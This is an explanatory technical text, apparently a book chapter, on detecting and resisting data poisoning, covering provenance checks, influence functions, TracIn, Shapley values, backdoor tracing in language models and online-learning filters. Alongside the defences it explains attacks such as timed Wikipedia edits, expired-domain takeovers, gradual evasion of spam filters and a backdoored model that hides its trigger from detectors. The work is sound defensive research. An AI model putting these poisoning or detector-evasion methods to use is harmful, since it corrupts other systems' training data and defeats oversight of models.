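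Wikipedia is an extreme case of a mixed source. Twice a month it publishes a snapshot of its contents, which developers use as training data. An attacker who knows the schedule can make edits shortly before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to undo them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign partner agencies, cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. A test that treats the site as one source has to accept or reject all of it. Testing by editor would be more useful, but only if the snapshot recorded who wrote each passage and attackers did not open more accounts to avoid detection.

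### Signed records of origin

All these methods depend on accurate provenance. If attackers could falsify it, they could send poison under a competitor's name and get the competitor's data thrown out, or scatter the poison over many honest sources.

Cryptography can make such falsification much harder. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane describe a system called VAMP. The creator of a dataset calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The creator puts the hash in a file called a manifest, with information about the dataset, and signs the manifest with a private key. VAMP also records the manifest in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Before training, the developer checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Large datasets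 can have a separate hash for each chunk. Hashing requires reading the data only once, so it takes far less computation than training a model for every source.

A valid signature shows who signed the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the data are trustworthy. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a regulator that trains a model on readings from sensors around factories to learn which chemicals harm air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside the sensors on days when the air is good, so that the model learns to treat the chemical as harmless. The sensors would measure correctly and sign their readings, so the poisoned data would have valid signatures. The signatures still help, because they let the regulator test all the readings from that factory together.

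A source can also change owners. Some large image datasets consist only of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images on it while keeping the reputation its previous owner earned. NSA, CISA and FBI report that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset can cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Hashes recorded when the curator first collected the images would expose the replacement. Pages gathered directly from the web have no earlier trusted copy to compare with, and the agencies consider lists of trusted domains insufficient. They suggest, for instance, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, so the protection depends on how much each one costs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also calls for ways to detect when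 attackers have taken over an authoritative source.

Training only on a few reliable sources would reduce these risks, but *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that good training data are scarce and that even trusted sources may be unreliable.

Two studies from 2026 tested provenance checks on data that AI agents look up while working, rather than on training data. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) concerns false entries, containing no suspicious instructions, in an agent's stored memory. A content filter caught none of 360 poisoned entries, so all the protection came from ranking entries by how much the system trusted their source. The default setting for that ranking in the researchers' released software was wrong.

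In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), agents doing scientific research came across a poisoned dataset. When told to act as careful scientists, they fully identified the poisoning in 14% of runs. An audit of the dataset's origin raised this to 59%.

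## Estimating a point's contribution without retraining

Testing by source reduces the number of retrainings, but every source still needs at least one. A defender can instead train the model once and use calculus to estimate how much each point changed it. Razmi and Xiong mention one such method, the influence function, as a way to find the points with the most impact with less computation.

These estimates measure performance by the loss, a number for how wrong the model's answer to an example is. They use the loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly.

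### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depends on individual observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss on *n* points. At that minimum, the average gradient over the *n* points is zero. Removing a point *z* takes away its share of that average, (1/*n*) × ∇L(*z*), where ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The remaining gradients no longer average to zero, so the minimum moves.

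How far it moves depends on the curvature of the average loss. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, a small step restores the balance, and if the loss is nearly flat, it takes a long one. Dividing the leftover slope by the curvature gives the length of the step:

shift in the parameters when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

H is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope of the loss for each parameter changes as each parameter changes. For a model with one parameter, H⁻¹ is 1 divided by the curvature. With many parameters, multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions where the training data hardly constrain the model.

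To find the effect on performance, the defender multiplies this shift by the gradient of the loss on the validation set *V*:

change in validation loss when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇L(*V*) · H⁻¹∇L(*z*)

If the result is positive, the loss would rise without *z*, so the point helps the model. Poison that harms general performance should give a negative result.

### Why the estimate is worst for powerful points

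The mean of a set of numbers is about the simplest model there is. It has one parameter, θ, and it minimises the average of the loss ½(θ − *x*)² over the data. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the mean is 2. The gradient for the last number is 2 − 10 = −8 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated shift on removing it is

(1/5) × 1 × (−8) = −1.6

The true shift is −2, because the mean of the other four numbers is 0. The estimate is too small because H still includes the removed point. H is computed from five points, but only four remain after the removal, so the true shift is 5/4 of the estimate. If the removed number were 1 instead of 10, the estimate would be −0.16 and the true shift −0.2, so the ratio would be the same but the error would be a tenth as large.

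In a dataset of 10,000 numbers, the error would be only 0.01%. But in other models a single point can supply most of the curvature. Take a straight line through the origin, fitted by least squares to nine clean points at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and one poisoned point at *x* = 10, *y* = −10. The clean points alone give a slope of 1, and adding the poisoned point changes it to −0.83. Removing that point raises the slope by 1.83, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.15. The poisoned point supplies 92% of the curvature, and it has pulled the line so close to itself that its gradient is much smaller than it would be on the line fitted to the clean points.

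An attacker who can add only a few points has good reason to choose such powerful ones. Even so, the estimate for the poisoned point is nine times as large as for any honest point, so a defender who checks the points with the largest estimates first would find it immediately. A method can therefore be good at finding poison even if it predicts the result of retraining badly. An accurate prediction can also be useless to the defender, as when a method correctly predicts that removing one of many copies changes nothing.

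Errors also grow when the defender removes several points together. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, adding the separate estimates for the two tens gives a shift in the mean of −2.4, but removing both shifts it by −4, from 4 to 0. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction for groups. On linear models, the correction brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

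In these examples, the curvature is the same at all parameter values. In most models it varies, so a large shift in the parameters takes the model to a region where H no longer describes the loss. Koh and Liang leave open how to estimate the effect of large changes to the training data, such as removing all the patients from one hospital.

### Calculating it for large models

H has one entry for every pair of parameters. Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so H had 61 million entries. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

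Koh and Liang avoid writing out the table. The defender needs only the product H⁻¹∇L(*V*), and a computer can multiply H for one training point by any list of numbers in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient. The method they found fastest works as follows:

1. Start with ∇L(*V*) as the first guess at the product.
2. Draw a random training point and multiply its own Hessian by the current guess.
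3. Subtract the result from the guess, then add ∇L(*V*) to get the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess settles, then repeat the whole procedure a few times and average the results.

The guess converges to H⁻¹∇L(*V*), the product the defender wants. Each training point then needs only one gradient and one dot product.

On 55,000 images of digits, ten repetitions of 5,000 steps were enough for accurate estimates, for a total of 50,000 multiplications and 55,000 gradients. Leave-one-out retraining would require about 3 billion gradients even if each training run went through the images only once. Koh and Liang retrained the classifier without each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and the changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

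That classifier was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss usually has many, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The curvature can then be negative in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature points the step the wrong way. Koh and Liang handle this by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature. They tried it on a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

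This test was fairly easy because they measured the actual change by continuing training from the existing parameters without the image, instead of starting again, which left out most of the random variation between runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

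### Adding up effects during training

TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence", does not need a minimum. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up how much the loss on a chosen example fell or rose each time training used *z*. For a small step of size β, the reduction is about

β × ∇L(*V*) · ∇L(*z*)

This is the product from the earlier discussion of poisoned batches, calculated for one point instead of a whole batch.

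Suppose a model that learns a mean is at θ = 1, the validation value is 0 and the next training point is a poisoned 10. The validation gradient is 1 and the training gradient is −9. Their product, multiplied by a step size of 0.1, is −0.9, so the method predicts that the validation loss will rise by 0.9. The step actually moves θ to 1.9 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.805, a rise of about 1.3. The estimate is low because the validation gradient grew during the step. Real training mostly uses smaller steps. In a digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes at single steps.

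Saving the parameters at every step would take too much storage, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals. It calculates the product for every training point at each checkpoint and adds up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing them from periods when the loss was falling steadily. Once the model has learned an example well, its gradient on that example is close to zero, so a late checkpoint may reveal little about poisoned examples the model has fully learned.

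Pruthi and colleagues also argue that TracIn handles near copies better than influence functions do. An influence function approximates leave-one-out retraining, so near copies mask each other's effect, whereas TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

The original definition assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. When training uses batches, Pruthi and colleagues divide the effect of each step among the batch's examples according to their gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this can exaggerate the influence of outliers, because a few unusual examples have very large gradients.

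### Shapley values from one training run

Data Shapley, described earlier, normally requires a separate training run for each subset of the data it evaluates. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the same rule to each step of a single run. The rule divides the change in validation loss at that step among the points in the current batch, and a point's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its shares over the whole run.

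The simplest version treats the effects of the points in a batch as independent. Each point's value is then the product that TracIn adds up. A second version includes the curvature of the validation loss, so one point's effect can depend on the others in the batch. In the example with the mean, this adds the 0.405 that the first estimate missed. If the batch contains two copies of the poisoned 10 and the effect of each on the step is unchanged, the second version assigns a rise of 1.71 to each, which adds up to the actual rise in loss of 3.42.

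Calculating a separate gradient for every training example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the dot product of two gradients without forming either one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient for one example has a million entries, but each entry is the product of one number from a list of 1,000 and one from another list of 1,000. The dot product of two such gradients therefore equals the dot product of their first lists times the dot product of their second lists, which takes about 2,000 multiplications. Ordinary training already produces these lists, so the defender only has to add the validation examples to each batch.

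Wang and colleagues timed both versions on GPT-2, a small language model that takes about four days to train on one A100 processor. The simple version took almost the same time as normal training, and the version with curvature took about twice as long. The relative error in estimating the change in loss at one step was under 10% for the simple version and under 4% for the version with curvature.

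The following table compares the methods.

| Method | Extra computation after or during one training run | What the defender stores | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One gradient per point, and roughly as many multiplications by the Hessian | The final model | Training reached a minimum, and removing the point changes little |
| TracIn with checkpoints | One gradient per point at each checkpoint | Several copies of the model | Steps are small, and the checkpoints represent the steps between them |
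| In-Run Shapley, simple version | Almost none | One running total per point | Steps are small, and the validation set exists before training |
| In-Run Shapley with curvature | About one more training run | One running total per point | As above, though slightly larger steps are acceptable |

These methods all estimate a point's effect on one model, usually the one the defender intends to use, so they don't have to separate that effect from the random variation between runs. Wang and colleagues consider the focus on a single model an advantage over retraining, which measures the average effect across many possible models.

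However, adding up a point's effects at each training step does not show what would have happened without the point. In the attack by Pang and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed during the poisoned updates and then collapsed after one clean batch. An in-run calculation would probably attribute nearly all the damage to the clean batch, because the loss rose at that step. It cannot account for how the earlier updates made the model vulnerable.

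Wang and colleagues also scored a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the texts had negative values in the version with curvature. A new model trained without the negative-value texts reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. Nobody had planted poison in this sample, and some of the rejected texts may only have differed from the validation set. The result suggests that the values are useful for judging data quality, but it does not provide a detection rate for an attack.

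### Finding false labels

The simplest test on damaged data uses self-influence, a training point's influence on the loss for that same point. A mislabelled point usually scores high because the rest of the data do not support its label. The test requires no validation set.

Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails from a public spam collection, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. The simulated checker found the flipped labels faster this way than by checking at random or starting with the emails on which the model had the highest loss.

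Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, giving 10% of the training images the wrong label that a correctly trained model scored highest. Checking the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, or 10,000 images, would uncover more than 4,000 of the 5,000 false labels, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size. Checking as many images ranked by influence functions or by another method would uncover fewer than 2,500. To save computation, Pruthi and colleagues applied both influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer of the network.

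Self-influence makes falsely labelled poison fairly easy to find. The dictionary attack is harder to find because it uses correctly labelled spam, and an attacker who sends many similar messages makes their label easy for the model to predict. Self-influence also flags legitimate examples that the model had to memorise because nothing else in the data resembles them.

Attackers can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang altered training images imperceptibly, in the direction that would most increase the loss on a chosen target. Their classifier distinguished dogs from fish, and they trained only its last layer, on 1,800 images. For 57% of the 591 targets, altering one training image changed the prediction. Altering ten worked for all but one target.

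### Tracing a known error in a small model

Influence estimates do better when the defender starts from a specific mistake by the model. In one experiment, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the training data, they removed 20 who had not returned, so three of the four left had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

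For one of these errors, the influence estimates of the four children were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. Three of the children had a harmful influence and one had a helpful influence. The problem was less clear from the model's learned weights, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child.

### Backdoors in language models

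The same approach has worked much less well in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions and answers. They had poisoned 250 of these by adding the word "TY" before the instruction and reversing the sentiment of the answer. The trigger then worked on more than 99% of test prompts. Each detection method was given a triggered prompt and the bad answer, and ranked the training examples by their influence on that answer.

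In a second experiment, the 250 bad examples contained harmful content, and the methods had to trace a harmful answer back to them. The next table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The percentages are the share of the 250 highest-ranked examples that were poisoned. The times are for the second experiment, with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added parameters.

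| Method | Backdoor examples found | Harmful examples found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 5% | – |
| Influence function | 6% | 10% | 20.1 |
| TracIn, adjusted for gradient size | 7% | 19% | 0.5 |
| LESS | 7% | 24% | 0.6 |
| RepT | 100% | 99% | 0.4 |

LESS compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size. This matters because shorter answers tend to have larger gradients in a language model, whatever they contain. In the second experiment, nine of the ten examples it ranked highest were harmful, but its precision fell quickly further down the list. In the backdoor experiment, it found only slightly more poison than random selection would have.

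RepT, Li and colleagues' own method, records the numbers that one layer produces at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how those numbers would have to change to produce the first word of the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their records are to the record for the bad answer, rather than by comparing changes to the model's parameters. Each record takes about 14 kilobytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for a full gradient of the same model. For 5,000 examples, the totals are 70 megabytes and 125 terabytes.

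RepT's speed advantage was much larger when Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's parameters. RepT took 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140 hours and influence functions ran out of memory.

RepT's near-perfect result has two limits. The defender must already have seen the backdoor work, as with tRONI. Every poisoned example also began with the same word, so a defender who recognised that word as the trigger could have found all 250 with a text search. The experiment compared RepT only with six methods that use parameter gradients, so it does not show how much better RepT is than looking for similar text.

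The gradient methods may also fail only on backdoors that closely resemble clean data. When Li and colleagues planted 100 factual errors, such as answers that confused silver with sodium, among 1,000 examples, influence functions did fairly well in their ten highest-ranked examples, of which 60% to 98% were false, depending on the model and the error. In the top 100, the share fell to between 28% and 43%, while RepT reached 88% to 98%.

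Attribution can also detect triggered inputs after deployment. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect detection on language models with backdoors, including a model trained to hide the trigger from detectors that examine its internal numbers. Two such detectors performed close to chance. Blocking a triggered input protects the user but leaves the poisoned examples in the training set.

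### Screening a million examples

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient comparison to much larger datasets with a method called SimpleLoRIF. The method calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. It leaves out curvature because it is meant to rank examples for removal and does not need to predict the effect of retraining.

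Reddy and colleagues tested the method on training data that cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An attacker could plant such code without including any openly harmful text. The test set contained 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful answers from a model already trained on the insecure code, then scored each program by how closely its gradient resembled the gradients of those answers.

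A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a defender willing to lose 10% of the secure programs would remove about 61% of the insecure ones for Mistral and 18% for Qwen. If only one program in a thousand were insecure, more than 99% of the removed programs would be secure in either case.

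Reddy and colleagues then used the method to remove the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate into answering harmful requests. The success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%, and the models kept most of their abilities or improved slightly. Removing a fifth of the data is acceptable when the aim is a somewhat safer model, but it would be a crude way to remove a few hundred poisoned examples and might leave enough of them for a backdoor to work.

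### The examples that reveal the harm

Every estimate that uses ∇L(*V*) depends on the validation set just as a retraining test does, so it reveals almost nothing about a backdoor if no validation example contains the trigger.

RepT can be used only after the model has given a bad answer, so it is useful for investigation but not for screening. Reddy and colleagues use a collection of typical harmful answers to look for a general kind of harm without knowing the exact attack. However, they found that one model's gradients do not always carry over to another model's answers, and in the test on insecure code, the model had already learned the bad behaviour. Self-influence uses no outside examples but cannot distinguish a harmful point from an unusual one.

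In-Run Shapley also requires the validation set to exist before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that this can limit its use in real-time learning. If the defender later learns of an attack on a new customer's mail, the totals from the original run don't measure how each training point contributed to it. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and using them to estimate the values for the new examples, which is close to what TracIn does. The defender then has to store the old models and data.

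### Using estimates on a stream

When the model changes, the influence estimates for all stored points go out of date, because both the gradients and the curvature depend on the current parameters. The defender has to go through the whole dataset again, but does not have to retrain for each point. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages a week, retesting every stored message by retraining meant processing 48 billion messages in the first year. If the filter is a logistic regression that trains in one pass, and the curvature calculation takes about as much work as another pass, training the filter and scoring every message each week would process about 4 million over the same period. The total work still grows with the square of time, as it does for periodic retraining without any defence.

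TracIn and In-Run Shapley suit online learning better. Each new point adds one product to the record, and later updates do not change earlier products, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of new points. A defender can calculate a point's product before the model learns from it, because Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula also works for points outside the training set. But the product covers only the point's immediate effect on the current model. Wang and colleagues designed the In-Run Shapley shortcut for plain stochastic gradient descent, and used its values as an approximation for models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam.

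Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, tested influence functions on a data stream. Their defence starts with a logistic regression trained on 100 to 8,000 earlier points. A filter first rejects any new point that lies too far from the centre of its class. For each remaining point, the defence estimates how far the point would shift the model's parameters and compares this with the average for recent points. If the shift is at least as large as the average, the defence alters the point to reduce its influence before the model learns from it.

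This method needs no validation set because it measures only the size of the shift, not whether the shift is good or bad. The curvature was easy to calculate because the datasets had only 4 to 57 features.

Seetharaman and colleagues compared the full defence with the filter alone on six datasets, with four learning-rate settings for each. In one attack, the poison made up 10% of the stream and nearly all of it passed the filter. Against this attack, adding the influence step improved accuracy in 7 of the 24 combinations, made no difference in 13 and reduced it in 4. The largest gain was from 66% to 78%, on images of the digits 1 and 7. The largest loss was from 76% to 58%, on a dataset of banknotes.

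Against a second attack, the influence step raised accuracy on the digits from 58% to 92% at one learning rate, probably by limiting the effect of unusual clean points on a model that was learning too fast. The filter had already removed most or all of the poison, and the two figures are identical whether the attacker supplied 5%, 10% or 15% of the data. On artificial data with no attack, the filter reduced accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the influence step reduced it further to 66%.

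Seetharaman and colleagues report neither running times nor the share of poisoned points that the influence step identified. Their results show that, for a small linear model, the calculation can be done as each point arrives, but they give little evidence that it identifies poisoned points better than a filter that ignores contribution.

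## Checking and limiting updates as data arrive

Some defences for online learning check each point once, when it arrives, without training a second model to test the point's effect. Each check takes about as much work as one distance calculation or one model update. In the earlier example, screening 10,000 records a day by retraining kept 21 machines busy. If each record has 784 features, calculating the distance of all 10,000 from a reference point takes about 8 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

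### Filters based on distance

To set up a distance filter, the defender takes some trusted data and calculates the centre of each class, which is the average of its examples. Let *c* be the centre of the class that an arriving point *x* claims to belong to, and *c*′ the centre of the other class. A centroid filter accepts the point if it lies close enough to its own centre:

|*x* − *c*| ≤ τ

A slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres:

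|(*c* − *c*′) · (*x* − *c*)| ≤ τ

Suppose the two class centres are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and two points arrive labelled as the first class. One is at (2, 5), which is 5 units from its centre but no nearer to the other class. The other is at (−0.5, 0), which is only 2.5 units from its centre but more than halfway to the other class's centre. A centroid filter with τ = 3 rejects the first point and accepts the second. A slab filter with τ = 8 accepts the first, which scores 0, and rejects the second, which scores 10.

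Like RONI, these filters accept or reject a point before the model learns from it. But they measure only how typical the point is of its class, not whether it lowers accuracy. They also depend on trusted data that the attacker cannot alter.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies both filters and two other defences for a logistic regression model that learns online. The first of these other defences rejects any point whose feature vector has a norm above a limit (|*x*| > *R*). In the second, an annotator labels every point, so the attacker can choose only its features. The attacker knows the filter and the entire data stream, can insert points anywhere, and wants to move the model's parameters to a chosen target.

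Wang and colleagues call the attacker's situation easy if a simple attack reaches the target quickly. The number of poisoned points then grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so getting ten times closer to the target takes a fixed number of extra points. In the hard situation, no number of points is enough, and in intermediate cases the result depends on the details.

The difference comes from the directions in which the filter lets an attacker move the parameters. With labels of +1 and −1, each update moves them by a positive multiple of *yx*, the features multiplied by the label. The attack is easy if the filter accepts points of every small size that move the parameters straight towards the target, but no combination of updates can reach the target if all the permitted ones lie in a convex region that contains nothing in its direction.

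A limit on overall size is always in the easy regime because it permits small pushes in every direction. A smaller *R* makes the attacker send more points but also rejects more clean ones. The centroid and slab filters become easy to defeat when their cut-offs are wide enough to include the origin, the point where all features are zero. With tighter cut-offs, both can prevent an attacker from reversing the model.

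The slab filter can use a tight cut-off without rejecting many honest examples, even when there are many features. Suppose each centre is 2 units from the origin and every feature of an honest example varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 features, a typical honest example lies about 10 units from its centre, almost all of it perpendicular to the line between the centres. A centroid filter that accepts such examples also accepts a point at the origin. A slab filter measures distance only along the line, so it can set its cut-off just under 2 units, which excludes the origin and still accepts about 95% of honest examples.

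How much an annotator limits an attack depends on the attacker's goal. If the correct labels follow a straight-line rule through the origin, every correctly labelled point pushes the model partly towards that rule, so the attacker cannot make the model learn the opposite rule. Attacks with smaller goals can still work, as the dictionary attack did with correctly labelled spam.

Wang and colleagues tested the three automatic filters on tumour data with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two sets of images with 784. The attacker could use 80 to 200 points to reverse the model. The slab filter did best, and remained in the hard regime at cut-offs that accepted 70% to 80% of clean examples. Under tight filters, some attacks that the theory predicted would succeed failed because the attacker ran out of points. These attacks succeeded when the model had a higher learning rate.

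In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions, could not see future data, and tried to cause errors throughout. Errors were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter filters discarded too much of the data the model needed. Even the better settings rejected 30% or 10% of clean examples, while the calibrated version of RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages.

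The difficulty of the learning task also mattered. On the film reviews, an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more errors than there were poisoned points, whereas clean examples quickly undid the damage on the tumour data. Wang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for two artificial tasks, each with one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples when the task has a single feature that always reveals the label. If there are instead 10,000 features and each clean example uses only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

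In the second task, a given feature appears in about one of every 10,000 clean examples, and that example can change the feature's weight by at most 1. A poisoned point can spread its effect over all 10,000 features, changing each weight by up to 0.01. By the time one clean example with that feature arrives, 1,000 poisoned points can have changed its weight by up to 10.

### Rules that use the current model

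*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) proposes a rejection rule, inspired by RONI, that uses the current model instead of a class centre, which does not reflect what the model has already learned. If the model gives the arriving point's label a probability below a threshold, the defender rejects the point and leaves the model unchanged. An ordinary update already requires calculating this probability, so the check adds almost no computation.

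RONI measures a point's effect on the model, whereas this rule estimates it indirectly. In logistic regression, if the model gives the label a probability *p*, the update to that class's parameters is proportional to 1 − *p*. Points whose labels have a low probability would therefore change the model most for their size. The rule needs no validation set, but it does not distinguish harmful changes from useful corrections, and it assumes that the current model is already fairly good.

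Collinge and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier of handwritten digits under an attack meant to make it confuse 6 and 9. Poison made up 10% of the data during the attack. Without a defence, errors between the two digits rose from 12% to 25%, while overall accuracy changed little. Rejecting points with a probability below 0.1 prevented the increase and did no visible harm when there was no attack. Collinge and colleagues recommend a separate rejection mechanism for each class, because an attack on one or two classes may hardly affect the overall error.

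Gradient clipping accepts every point but limits how far it can move the model. If the gradient *g* of a batch is longer than a limit *L*, the defender shortens it to *L* without changing its direction:

*g* × min(1, *L* / |*g*|)

Clipping limits the length of each gradient. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 moves the model only a fifth as far as it otherwise would. The only extra work is measuring the gradient's length. Unlike RONI, clipping does not compare models, and it applies the same limit to poisoned and clean data.

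Gradient clipping limits each update separately. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient limit of 1, one update moves the parameters by at most 0.1, but 1,000 updates in the same direction can move them by 100. Zhu and colleagues also point out that clipping leaves poison with small gradients unchanged and slows ordinary training.

### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

Collinge and colleagues also tried running two copies of the classifier with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. The fast copy keeps up with changes in the data, while a short attack barely affects the slow one. The system's prediction is a weighted average:

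*w* × (fast model's prediction) + (1 − *w*) × (slow model's prediction)

The defender keeps adjusting *w* to reduce the loss on a validation set, which in the experiment contained 200 clean images. Like RONI, this method uses validation data to choose between two models. However, both models learn from every point, and the defender never finds out which points were poisoned.

Before the attack, *w* was 0.92, the highest value allowed. When 17% of the data became poisoned, *w* gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow model largely determined the predictions. After the attack, the fast model recovered and *w* returned to 0.92. Each batch of 32 images required two updates instead of one. Scoring both models on all 200 validation images after each batch would add 400 predictions, or about 13 per arriving image.

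This defence works best against short attacks, because a long one eventually reaches the slow model too. Honest changes in the data can also cause trouble if the validation images are out of date. The slow model will then score better on those images just when the fast one has learned something new. Collinge and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead validate on a rolling window of recent training data. This keeps the validation set up to date, but the window will contain poison during an attack.

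### Slow attacks and honest novelty

An attacker can get past a rule that checks each point once by moving the model in small steps. Suppose a mail filter uses online logistic regression with a learning rate of 0.1, and the rule rejects any point whose label has a probability below 10% under the current model. The model gives a message with ten equally weighted suspicious words a 1% probability of being legitimate. If the attacker sends the whole message and gets a user to label it legitimate, the rule rejects it.

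A message with only four of the words has a probability of about 14%, so it passes, and learning from it makes the filter a little less suspicious of those four. After eight such messages, with the attacker rotating the words so that each appears at least three times, the full message has a probability of about 12% and also passes. Legitimate training data arriving in between would undo some of this, so a real attacker might need more messages. Collinge and colleagues accept that subtle and persistent attacks may get through, but argue that the rule is still useful because it forces attackers to use such attacks.

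Like RONI, the rule can also reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam that resembles ordinary mail. If the filter gives them a 5% probability of being spam, it rejects them and remains unchanged, so it rejects the next ones too. Collinge and colleagues warn that a high threshold makes it harder for the model to adapt to natural changes, while a low one admits more poison. Distance filters with fixed centres have the same problem, because the centres that an attacker cannot move also fail to follow changes in the honest data.

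### Comparing the model with its earlier self

The method of Zhu and colleagues measures how much an image's label probabilities differ between the current model and an older copy. Images made for an accumulative attack are tailored to the model's current state, so they usually affect the older copy differently.

RONI also compares two models, but they are meant to differ only in whether the candidate was used in training. The two models in this check differ by everything learned since the older copy was saved, and the defender measures their disagreement instead of their accuracy. The defender has to store one old model and, for most images, make one extra prediction.

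If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the method keeps the image but changes its pixels in several small steps to fit the label better, stopping once the disagreement falls below the threshold. Each step requires a gradient, so suspicious images take more computation than others. Clean images also produce more disagreement as training continues, so the defender raises the threshold over time. On CIFAR-10, the threshold started at 0.5 and rose by 0.02 with each batch.

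Zhu and colleagues compared this method with gradient clipping and with an older method that alters every image. They ran the comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives test accuracy after 100 clean batches and after an accumulative attack.

| Dataset | Data received | No defence | Clipping | Altering every image | Altering suspicious images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
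| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 84.4% | 86.2% | 77.2% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | 50.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| SVHN | Clean | 93.4% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | Attack | 70.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 55.8% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack | 32.6% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 45.4% |

The selective method did best under attack on all three datasets, but its lead over clipping was only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Clipping did better on clean data for two of the three, by more than five points on CIFAR-100. Clipping therefore provided most of the protection while requiring almost no computation and no old copy of the model.

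The comparison with an older model also depends on which copy the defender saved. With ResNet networks, the older and newer models disagreed more on poisoned images than on clean ones at every interval tested, from 4 to 36 epochs (passes through the training data). With VGG-11 networks, they disagreed less on poisoned images at five of the six intervals up to 24 epochs, and the poisoned images stood out clearly only from 28 epochs onwards.

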